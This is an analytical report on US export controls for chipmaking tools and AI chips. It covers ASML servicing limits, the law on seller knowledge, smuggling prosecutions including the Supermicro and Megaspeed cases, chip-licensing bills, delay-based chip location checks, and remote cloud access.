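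The servicing clause is now softer than the complete ban that opponents often describe. According to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, the Senate version would require companies to get a licence for repairs, software updates and other support at designated Chinese facilities, and the policy would be to refuse it. Factories that aren't designated could still get help, and the Commerce Department could in principle make an exception. For ASML's largest Chinese customers, the clause may differ little from a complete ban, since the named companies are the ones with the most advanced factories.

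The Dutch government's main objection is about sovereignty. It calls the act's reach into other countries "unacceptable" and wants to decide licences case by case. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands was working to stop the bill from passing. Dutch officials also fear Chinese retaliation, such as limits on raw materials. In 2026 China adopted decrees with heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so ASML could face punishment in one country for obeying the other. Critics ask why ASML should give up sales of older machines to China when Nvidia has been allowed to sell advanced AI chips there.

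China provided 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025, and the company expects about 20% in 2026. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimates that a full servicing ban could reduce revenue by 14–15%. On 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, that would be more than €4.5 billion, several times the $1 billion to $1.5 billion that ASML is usually said to earn from servicing in China. His estimate presumably includes lost sales of machines that customers would stop buying if nobody could maintain them. Dassen also argues that the act would speed up China's work on its own tools, and other critics add that Chinese engineers could take apart and copy the scanners they already have.

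John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China and co-sponsored the bill, replies that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market. The sponsors also say the act would make competition fairer, because American toolmakers already face restrictions that their foreign rivals don't. Moolenaar and Dassen both expect China to try to replace ASML, but they disagree about whether continued sales and service would delay that or speed it up. Moolenaar has the better case on chips in the near term, because Huawei's Ascend processors are made with machines that ASML maintains. But Dassen may well be right that cutting off sales and service would lead China to build its own scanners sooner.

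A servicing ban would also make it harder to know what Chinese factories are making, a drawback that neither side emphasises. Engineers who maintain the machines can often see this, and the red flags and yearly confirmations depend on suppliers knowing such things. If ASML's engineers stop visiting, Chinese production will probably suffer, but Western governments will lose one of their better ways of measuring the effect.

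## What chip sellers must know about their buyers

ASML's engineers return to its machines for years after a sale and see the factories where they are used. A chip designer may never deal with the company that ends up using its chips, because a chip can pass through several owners first.

Take Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Nvidia sells it to a server builder such as Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), an American company, which puts eight of them in a server. The builder sells the server to a data-centre operator or to a distributor, and the operator may use it, rent it out or resell it. The records stay with whoever made each sale:

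| Sale | Who holds the records | What they usually leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Designer to server builder | Nvidia and the builder | Where the finished servers will go, unless Nvidia asks |
| Server builder to distributor or operator | The builder, which has serial numbers, a delivery address and a stated end user | Whether the stated end user keeps the servers |
| Distributor to operator | The distributor, often a small foreign company | What the operator does with them |
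| Resale by the operator | The operator and the new buyer | Anything either prefers to hide |

US rules require exporters to keep such records for five years and to name the final recipient when they ship, but exporters mostly get that name from the customer. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smuggled chips had reached China "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). This fairly describes the paperwork but understates what Nvidia can find out, because a company that rations scarce chips among large projects can insist on knowing who they are for.

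### Knowledge, red flags and diversion

Diversion means sending a lawfully sold chip to a user or place without the required licence. Until November 2026, an American company could generally send H200s to a Malaysian firm without a licence, as long as the firm had no parent in a restricted country, but anyone who then sent the chips on to Shanghai needed one. The EAR also forbid anyone to sell, ship, finance or service a controlled product with knowledge that a violation has happened or is about to happen. An earlier seller's liability for diversion therefore depends mainly on what it knew.

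Under the EAR, "knowledge" of a fact means being aware of it or aware that it is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning them. The definition also covers "reason to know", which is somewhat looser.

Under BIS's guidance on red flags, a seller who sees no warning signs may rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to verify it. If the seller sees a warning sign and can't resolve it, the seller must hold the shipment or take the matter to BIS. The warning signs BIS published for AI chips in May 2025 include a customer that bought no such chips before the first controls of October 2022, and a data centre that can't show it has enough electricity and cooling for its order.

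Suppose that in 2025 an American distributor receives an order from a Malaysian company for 500 H200 servers. Each can draw about 10 kilowatts, so together they could draw about 5 megawatts, not counting cooling. The buyer's building has a 1-megawatt connection, and the buyer secretly plans to send the servers to Shanghai.

If the distributor asks for the electricity contract and gets a convincing forgery that shows 8 megawatts, the distributor is not to blame for its ignorance, because it saw the risk, asked a sensible question and had no reason to doubt the answer.

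Now suppose the buyer sends the real contract, and a salesperson files it without comparing it with the order. This is carelessness, since the distributor's own files contain everything needed to expose the buyer, but no employee has noticed.

In a third version, a compliance officer does the calculation, suspects a resale and asks to visit the site. The sales director cancels the visit because a bad report would lose the company the order. Under the EAR, the director's wilful ignorance counts as knowledge.

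The careless distributor is the difficult case. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind only if they believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it, so recklessness is not enough. By that test the careless distributor wasn't wilfully blind. BIS could still argue that the distributor had reason to know and seek a civil fine, but a prison sentence requires a wilful violation.

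A rule based on warning signs also gives sellers a reason not to ask questions. A distributor that never asked for the electricity contract would have had fewer warning signs in its records than the one that asked and didn't read it. BIS reduces this incentive by naming the questions that a seller of AI chips ought to ask, so a missing answer is also a warning sign. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the November 2026 rule requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. A distributor with the same Malaysian order today would have to apply for a licence whether or not it suspected anything.

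### What prosecutors have charged

On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation of a network that had sent Nvidia chips to China. A Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company Hao Global had already pleaded guilty. According to the prosecutors' statement, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu and the company received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China, and they falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going.

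Prosecutors also charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. The complaint against Gong alleges that intermediaries bought chips by claiming the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries where exports needed no licence, and that workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. If so, the original sellers made what looked like domestic sales, which need no export licence. In *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), the law firm Arnold & Porter therefore advises companies to identify the end user even when the buyer is American.

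The case involving Supermicro is much larger. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company, with conspiring to divert its servers to China. They also charged Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be the end user. It allegedly had many of them repackaged in unmarked boxes and sent to China, including at least $510 million worth within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

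When Supermicro's compliance team came to audit the buyer in August 2025, it allegedly saw some of the thousands of non-working replica servers that the defendants had arranged. Prosecutors say the defendants reused some of these replicas to try to pass a Commerce Department inspection. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left the board, and that Chang has not appeared in court.

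Supermicro is not a defendant. It says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme, and iTnews' *US arrests Super Micro co-founder for allegedly smuggling GPUs into China* quotes its statement that the alleged conduct broke company policy. On the prosecutors' account, its compliance staff were deceived, like the distributor with the forged contract. But one of the people who allegedly deceived them sat on the company's board, and the law can attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer, as it did with Cadence. The buyer was also too important to overlook, since it provided one in every 20 dollars that Supermicro earned from 2024 to 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). A company can easily afford to investigate such a large customer closely, but the risk of losing that customer's business is a strong reason not to.

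The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, took the case as proof that industry can't police itself, as the title of its *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) indicates. The case does show that a company's own audit can fail badly. But the replicas were also meant to fool government inspectors, so replacing company auditors with government inspectors would not obviously solve the problem.

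By November 2026 prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments that Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises.

### How many chips smugglers move

Prosecutions cover only the schemes that investigators catch, so researchers have tried to estimate the total. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist did so in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Their median estimate is that smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They worked from press reports and other public traces of smuggling, and had to judge how much of the trade leaves no trace. The range is wide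 because nobody can check that judgement. The Financial Times examined sales contracts and company filings, spoke to people in the trade, and reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in the previous three months.

The court cases offer a rough check on these numbers. If a chip and its share of the server cost about $40,000, then:

- Operation Gatekeeper: $160 million ÷ $40,000 = 4,000 chips
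- Supermicro servers allegedly diverted in spring 2025: $510 million ÷ $40,000 ≈ 13,000 chips
- All the Southeast Asian company's purchases: $2.5 billion ÷ $40,000 ≈ 63,000 chips

The price is an assumption, and the charges don't establish that every server in the last group went to China. Still, if prosecutors prove the second figure, one buyer moved more chips in a few weeks than the 10,000 that Grunewald and Fist give as the low end of their range for all of 2024. The trade may have grown since then, but 10,000 a year now looks too low. The cases provide much less evidence about the top of the range.

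### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a data-centre company in Singapore and a large customer of Nvidia. According to the joint statement, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct or indirect sales to the company. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

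The two departments confirmed all this on 16 November 2026 and promised to prosecute "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", as Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports. They announced no charges. A week later the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

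The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the no-sell listing, either from Nvidia or through third parties, and that the chips then went to China. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* relays this report and the companies' replies. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship to Megaspeed, and Megaspeed says it obeys all laws.

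The Times also reported that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS agents in August 2025 to say that a senior Commerce official had allowed him to contact them about the case. The agents refused to meet him, and the official told them to continue according to the rules, but some of their colleagues thought the contact could taint the investigation. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work. Stanciuc (2026) relays these details in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* but had not verified them independently. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

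At the Senate hearing, Huang explained why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Servers often sit in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them, and Nvidia had been checking Megaspeed's. By his account in The Korea Times, Nvidia began to suspect that Megaspeed was keeping it away from some of the servers, and Teter then put the company on the no-sell list. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating.

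He was more careful in his written statement, where he denied only that Nvidia had supplied restricted chips to buyers that it "believed" were diverting them to China or would do so, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). Neither a lack of proof nor a lack of belief settles the legal question, because under the EAR a seller can have knowledge without proof and can't protect itself by avoiding facts that would have changed its mind.

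Senators concentrated on what Huang knew. In November 2025, five months after Teter's decision, he told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips. He testified that he could not remember when he learned of the listing, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. His memory matters less for Nvidia's liability, because what its general counsel knew in June 2025 probably counts as the company's knowledge. Lawmakers also said that Huang had described Teter as responsible for export compliance, but that Teter told them he wasn't. Nvidia has since created the post of chief compliance officer.

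KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Representative Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness". The public evidence makes that charge hard to sustain for the period before June 2025, when Nvidia was at least trying to check what was in the boxes. The charge would be much more serious for the later period if Nvidia knowingly supplied a subsidiary of a company it had banned. If third parties supplied Speedmatrix, investigators would have to ask whether Nvidia knew, or avoided finding out, where those orders were going. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas in its smuggling investigations, but a person familiar with them told NPR that the department does not regard Nvidia as a target.

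Huang also described new measures to senators, including software to track chips, and told them that no company alone can stop smuggling. He is probably right about that, but Nvidia didn't need to stop all smuggling to notice that one very large customer was hiding boxes from it. Nvidia did notice, and how completely it acted on that is still disputed.

### When the government permits the sale

Nvidia's reply about Speedmatrix raises the question of how much responsibility a seller still has after the government approves a sale. The licences for China are the largest test of this.

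In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20, although the chip was below its main threshold, and in July it said it would grant the licences. In August President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from high-end chip sales to China in exchange for approvals, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025).

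The H200 is a much bigger concession. It does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so its TPP is also 15,832, nearly seven times that of the H20. The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a smuggling case that involved H200s, on the same day that Trump said he would allow sales of the chip to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. Among other conditions, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first, and a company may send China no more than half as many units of a chip as it sells to American customers.

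The government's share rose to 25%, which it collects as a tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing. It uses a tariff because the earlier 15% arrangement was open to legal challenge. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 law behind the export controls forbids fees for licence applications.

By May 2026, the Commerce Department had licensed nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the December hearing that Nvidia had "sold nearly a million advanced chips to China" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The licensing records don't support her claim because they count approvals, and Lau and colleagues note that none of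 the approved chips had shipped by May. Nvidia did sell $2.4 billion worth of chips to China in one quarter, before it halted H200 sales there. At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips.

A licensed seller meets its legal duty for the sale if its application was truthful and it keeps to the licence's conditions. The chips could still help cause harm later, and the seller can still refuse to supply them, as Nvidia did when it halted its shipments.

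It is more debatable whether the licence also removes blame. Huang told the committee that "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully". A good argument for this is that officials have intelligence reports that a chip company lacks, and voters can remove the politicians who direct those officials. Few people would want Nvidia to run its own foreign policy. A company that asks for a licence, tells officials everything it knows and accepts their answer has done most of what anyone could expect.

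But Huang lobbied for months to get the H200 approved, and Nvidia opposed bills that would have limited its sales. A company that campaigns for permission can't treat the decision as entirely someone else's. How much this adds to Nvidia's blame depends on whether its arguments were honest. Some informed people sincerely believe Huang's claim that restrictions mostly help Chinese competitors, but his assurances that Nvidia's chips were not being diverted are hard to reconcile with the company's own ban on Megaspeed.

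The revenue share gives the government a stake in the answer too. At 25%, sales of $2.4 billion would bring in roughly $600 million, which is trivial in a federal budget of some $7 trillion and unlikely to change a decision by itself. The revenue share does more damage to the argument for the controls, because it is harder for Washington to tell the Dutch that ASML must give up revenue for security while it collects a percentage of chip sales.

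### The AI Overwatch Act

Many members of Congress think the administration should not have this much discretion. The AI Overwatch Act, as Mast introduced it in the House, would have let Congress review and block individual licences for advanced chips, much as it can block arms sales. Senator Jim Banks had the act added to the Senate's defence bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

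The version now in negotiation goes beyond review and would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, reports Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg. Lau and colleagues describe a November draft in which the ban was permanent. The White House also added provisions to the act against Chinese companies' use of such chips through foreign data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

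Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, and Trump already says that China should not have it. On Eastland's account, the act would mainly prevent a reversal of that position. The government would still review H200 licence applications case by case. A seller of Blackwell chips could no longer use official permission as a defence, because no official would have the power to give it.

The act depends on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the negotiators needed, agreed to include in the bill the AI Overwatch Act, the Match Act and the Chip Security Act, which concerns tracking exported chips. Eastland reported on 4 December that congressional leaders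 expected to release the final text within days.

None of the three was law at that point. Both chambers still had to pass the final bill, and the president had to sign it, before 3 January 2027, when the new Congress takes over and unfinished bills lapse. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this one is likely to pass, but negotiators can still remove individual provisions late in the process. A year earlier Nvidia, with the White House's support, got them to drop the Gain AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on AI chips.

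## Chips that report their location

Nvidia became suspicious of Megaspeed while checking servers that were still in their boxes. Once a server is running, a seller could do much of this checking over the internet. Recent AI chips can prove their identity to a distant computer, and the time a chip takes to reply limits how far away it can be. The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills that lawmakers want to pass with the defence bill, would require a check on where exported chips are, by this method or another.

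### Measuring distance by delay

GPS is a poor way to catch smugglers, because its signals barely reach indoors and a cheap transmitter can imitate them. Researchers instead propose measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message. Each recent Nvidia chip holds its own secret cryptographic key, which should never leave the chip. The check works as follows:

1. A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
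2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip. Nobody could have prepared the reply in advance, because nobody knew the number.
4. The server works out the greatest possible distance from the time that has passed.

No signal outruns light, so the calculation is short:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

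Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If a chip's reply reaches a server 10 milliseconds after the server sends a request, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. A cautious regulator would allow for smugglers using radio links, which carry signals at nearly 300,000 km per second and raise the limit to 1,500 km.

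The reply time sets only an upper limit on the chip's distance. The chip could be in the next building, with the delay coming from indirect cable routes, busy equipment or the time needed to sign the number. At fibre speed, each millisecond of such delay adds 100 km to the limit, so a slow reply doesn't prove that anyone has moved the chip.

It also explains why the server must be nearby. Suppose a chip belongs in Kuala Lumpur and the server is in Singapore, about 300 km away. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore and the mainland is farther, so a 10-millisecond reply rules out both. If the server were in Los Angeles, some 14,000 km from Kuala Lumpur, a reply from Kuala Lumpur would take at least 140 milliseconds, and a chip anywhere in China could reply in that time.

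Several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip must be where their circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes using past measurements to estimate the most likely location. These estimates are more precise but easier to fool. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) warns that a smuggler could use fast private cables to make a chip seem closer than it is. That would defeat an estimate based on ordinary internet delays, but not the limit set by the speed of light.

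A more serious weakness is that the reply shows where the key is, and the key may not be in the chip. A smuggler who extracts the key could leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Simply relaying messages from Malaysia to China would not work, because the extra journey would delay the reply. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying chips by their physical quirks instead of a stored key. An early version recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests.

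*The Chip Security Act*, a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, accepts that smugglers could fool software checks, but argues that anyone supplying a large data centre would have to do so for thousands of chips. This is a good answer if extracting each key takes days of laboratory work, but a weaker one if smugglers find a software flaw that exposes every key or take control of a landmark server.

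Chips can't respond to location checks while they are in boxes, which is how the servers in the Supermicro case allegedly went to China. A single missed response could be due to a fault, a late installation or a diversion. But if 500 servers still haven't responded three months after delivery, someone should probably visit the buyer.

### Audits, inventories and signed statements

Avellar and Grunewald estimate, from earlier research, that delay checks would cost less than $1 million for changes to the chips' built-in software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. The alternatives differ in what they cost, how precise they are and whom they require officials to trust:

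| Method | Cost | What it can establish | What officials must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay check | Low per chip once the servers exist | A region, for chips that are switched on | The key and the landmark servers |
| On-site audit | High, since every visit takes staff and travel | The exact building, on the day of the visit | The inspectors, and the labels on the machines unless someone tests them |
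| Live video inspection | Moderate | The building, with less certainty | The camera and the video feed |
| Inventory records | Low | What the owner has written down | The owner's bookkeeping |
| Company attestation | Very low | What the company is willing to sign | The company's honesty |

An attestation is a signed statement that the chips are where they should be. Officials learn little about the chips from it, but they can more easily punish someone who lies, because making a false statement to BIS is itself an offence.

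Audits depend on sceptical inspectors. In the Supermicro case, the dummy servers allegedly carried copied labels and serial numbers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of everyone present and confirming that the machines work.

They also suggest a cheaper spot check, in which BIS would pick serial numbers at random and ask owners to send those chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. If a buyer had diverted 10% of a large order, 20 requests would include at least one diverted chip 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Removing 20 chips is a modest burden, since data centres already replace about nine in every 2,000 each year because of faults. But a smuggler whose Chinese customer cooperated could retrieve a few chips in time, since a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about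 four hours.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the costs and benefits of delay checks and physical inspections. It found delay checks more cost-effective and recommended adding a small number of inspections. The two methods work well together because an auditor who knows which chips have stopped responding can spend the travel budget on visiting the sites that hold them.

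### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the House version in March 2026. Eastland reports that the bill changed little in the negotiations over the defence package, though the final text was still pending in early December.

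The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department one year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. According to the passages quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the mechanism must allow reliable checks for diversion "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. It can be software, hardware or something physical, and periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site would count. The bill therefore doesn't guarantee that any chip will report its location, because Commerce could require only a yearly inventory instead of delay checks.

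Within the same year, Commerce would have to write a rule requiring a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still where it should be, or someone seems to have tampered with it. The department would also have two years to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the president signs the bill in December 2026, the first checks would be due by December 2027, and the stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030.

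Rehman, who is not a lawyer, thinks this is far too slow and points out that the original bill allowed only 180 days for the first step. Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because an operator who knows when auditors are coming can prepare for them. Commerce could fix that by ordering surprise visits, which the wording seems to allow. The wording covers chips when they are exported, re-exported or transferred, so it appears to miss an H100 that reached Malaysia in 2024 and stays there.

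### What Nvidia can already do

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill and a former physicist who has designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review, in which he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this".

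Nvidia's products support Foster's account, which would otherwise be weak evidence because he has nothing in writing and wants the bill to pass, and Nvidia did not comment. The company had announced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025, three months before the association's statement. An Nvidia official said at the time that the software could estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. That made "potentially infeasible" much harder to defend than "untested", which was still a fair description because software that works for willing customers may not work against smugglers.

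Nvidia is also making Fleet Intelligence mandatory for foreign neoclouds, a requirement it announced on 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing. The operator installs a program that sends data about the chips to a cloud service run by Nvidia. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but offers cryptographic proof of identity only for the newer two. The H100s and H200s in the smuggling cases are Hopper chips. Researchers have built a rudimentary delay check for the H100, so Nvidia could probably close the gap.

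The software covers more than 100,000 chips, which is less than 1% of the 15.8 million AI chips that DIGITIMES expects worldwide in 2026 alone. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a neocloud that refuses, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). The requirement applies only to neoclouds, so it would not cover a distributor or shell company that never claims to run a cloud business.

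In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs judged the earlier, voluntary version of the software unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to install it. Making the software compulsory helps because Nvidia can then treat a missing installation as a warning sign, even though smugglers still won't install it.

This would also change what Nvidia can claim not to know. A company that sees hundreds of a customer's chips stop reporting has a red flag to resolve, so it may prefer not to look. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* noted earlier in November that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used the software. The bill's reporting rule would be valuable because failed checks would have to reach BIS whether or not the seller wanted to see them.

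### Back doors and kill switches

Any feature that accepts messages from outside can contain a flaw that hackers exploit. A delay check adds little of this risk, since the chip only has to receive a number and return a signature, using a key it already has for other security purposes. Fleet Intelligence does much more, including gathering data on power use, memory traffic and how busy each chip is. Nvidia has published the program's code so that customers can inspect it, but a neocloud may still not want to share that data with a supplier that has invested in its competitors.

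*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which the chip measures its own distance from a landmark and reveals only that it is inside a permitted area. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that such proof could help customers show that their data stays in the country where the law requires it to be, so some might welcome it.

China's objection is harder to answer with better engineering. On 31 July 2025, about a week after the White House proposed exploring location checks, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had any, and nobody has published evidence of one. Beijing also had a commercial motive, because it was promoting domestic chips. Still, a Chinese operator could reasonably dislike software that lets an American company, subject to American law, see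 where the operator's chips are. Even a disclosed location check, which isn't a back door, gives Washington information that China would rather keep.

Much of the fear is about remote disabling, which is a separate function from tracking. A server can track a chip if the chip replies truthfully, but it can disable the chip only if the chip obeys a command to stop or will not start without permission. Fleet Intelligence cannot switch off a chip. *The Chip Security Act*, published by the campaign group CAIS Action Fund, says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as requiring them. Nvidia could still add one voluntarily, and Congress could require one later.

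Foster wants Congress to do roughly that. In 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. He now plans a bill for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify an operating licence before connecting. This would give the government some of the power over a sold chip that a cloud provider has over a rented one. Licensing is riskier than tracking, because a false alarm could shut down a hospital's computers rather than just waste an inspector's time, and a hacker who gained control of the licences could shut down whole data centres. Tracking is worth having without licensing, but customers have some reason to suspect that it will lead to licensing.

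Tracking chips by delay or by audit does not show who is using them or for what. A data centre in Malaysia could pass every location check while renting all its chips to a company in Beijing.

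## Cloud providers and computing rented at a distance

For several years, Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them. After the United States restricted the A100 in 2022, iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the Entity List, kept using the chip by renting access through third parties, according to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Much bigger deals followed. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought 32 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for about $100 million, for the Shanghai company INF Tech to use remotely. The chips stayed in Indonesia, so nobody had to smuggle them into China. Each rack holds 72 chips, so INF Tech would have access to about 2,300 chips of a generation that President Trump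 says China should not have.

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips in these years, according to a legal commentary in National Law Review (2026). Smugglers probably took some of those chips to China, but many stayed in the importing countries, where Chinese customers used them over the network. Megaspeed, a company under investigation for smuggling, also served Chinese customers this way, which appeared to be legal.

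Selling the chips needed a licence and renting them out didn't, which is strange for an export control meant to limit how much computing a company can do. A company that rents 2,300 chips can train the same model as one that owns 2,300. The renter is easier to stop, since the provider can end the rental, and it can't take the chips apart or install them on a military base. Those are reasons to prefer renting to selling, but they don't explain the difference in licensing.

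### Why BIS did not treat renting as exporting

This is because the EAR cover the movement of goods, software and technology. A tenant sends data to a machine and gets results back, but the machine stays where it is.

BIS set out this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion on cloud and grid computing and repeated it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that a provider of computing is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. Similarly, BIS did not consider it an export if a foreigner used a program on an American server but could not download it.

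This was sensible in 2009. Cloud customers mostly hosted websites and ran office software, and requiring a licence for each foreign customer would have burdened a young industry with almost no benefit to security. Few people expected that a customer would one day rent enough processors to train a model that governments worry about.

Other parts of American law already covered services. Treasury sanctions, for example, bar American providers from renting computing to a sanctioned Iranian bank. But most Chinese technology companies, including many on the Entity List, are not under these sanctions.

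### What a provider can observe

A cloud provider runs the machines for as long as the customer uses them. It has to send a bill, so it knows who is paying and from which account, how many chips of which type the customer has reserved, and for how long. Those numbers put a ceiling on the computing the customer can have done:

maximum compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed × rental time in seconds

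A customer who rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days can do at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 10²⁵ at 40% of peak speed.

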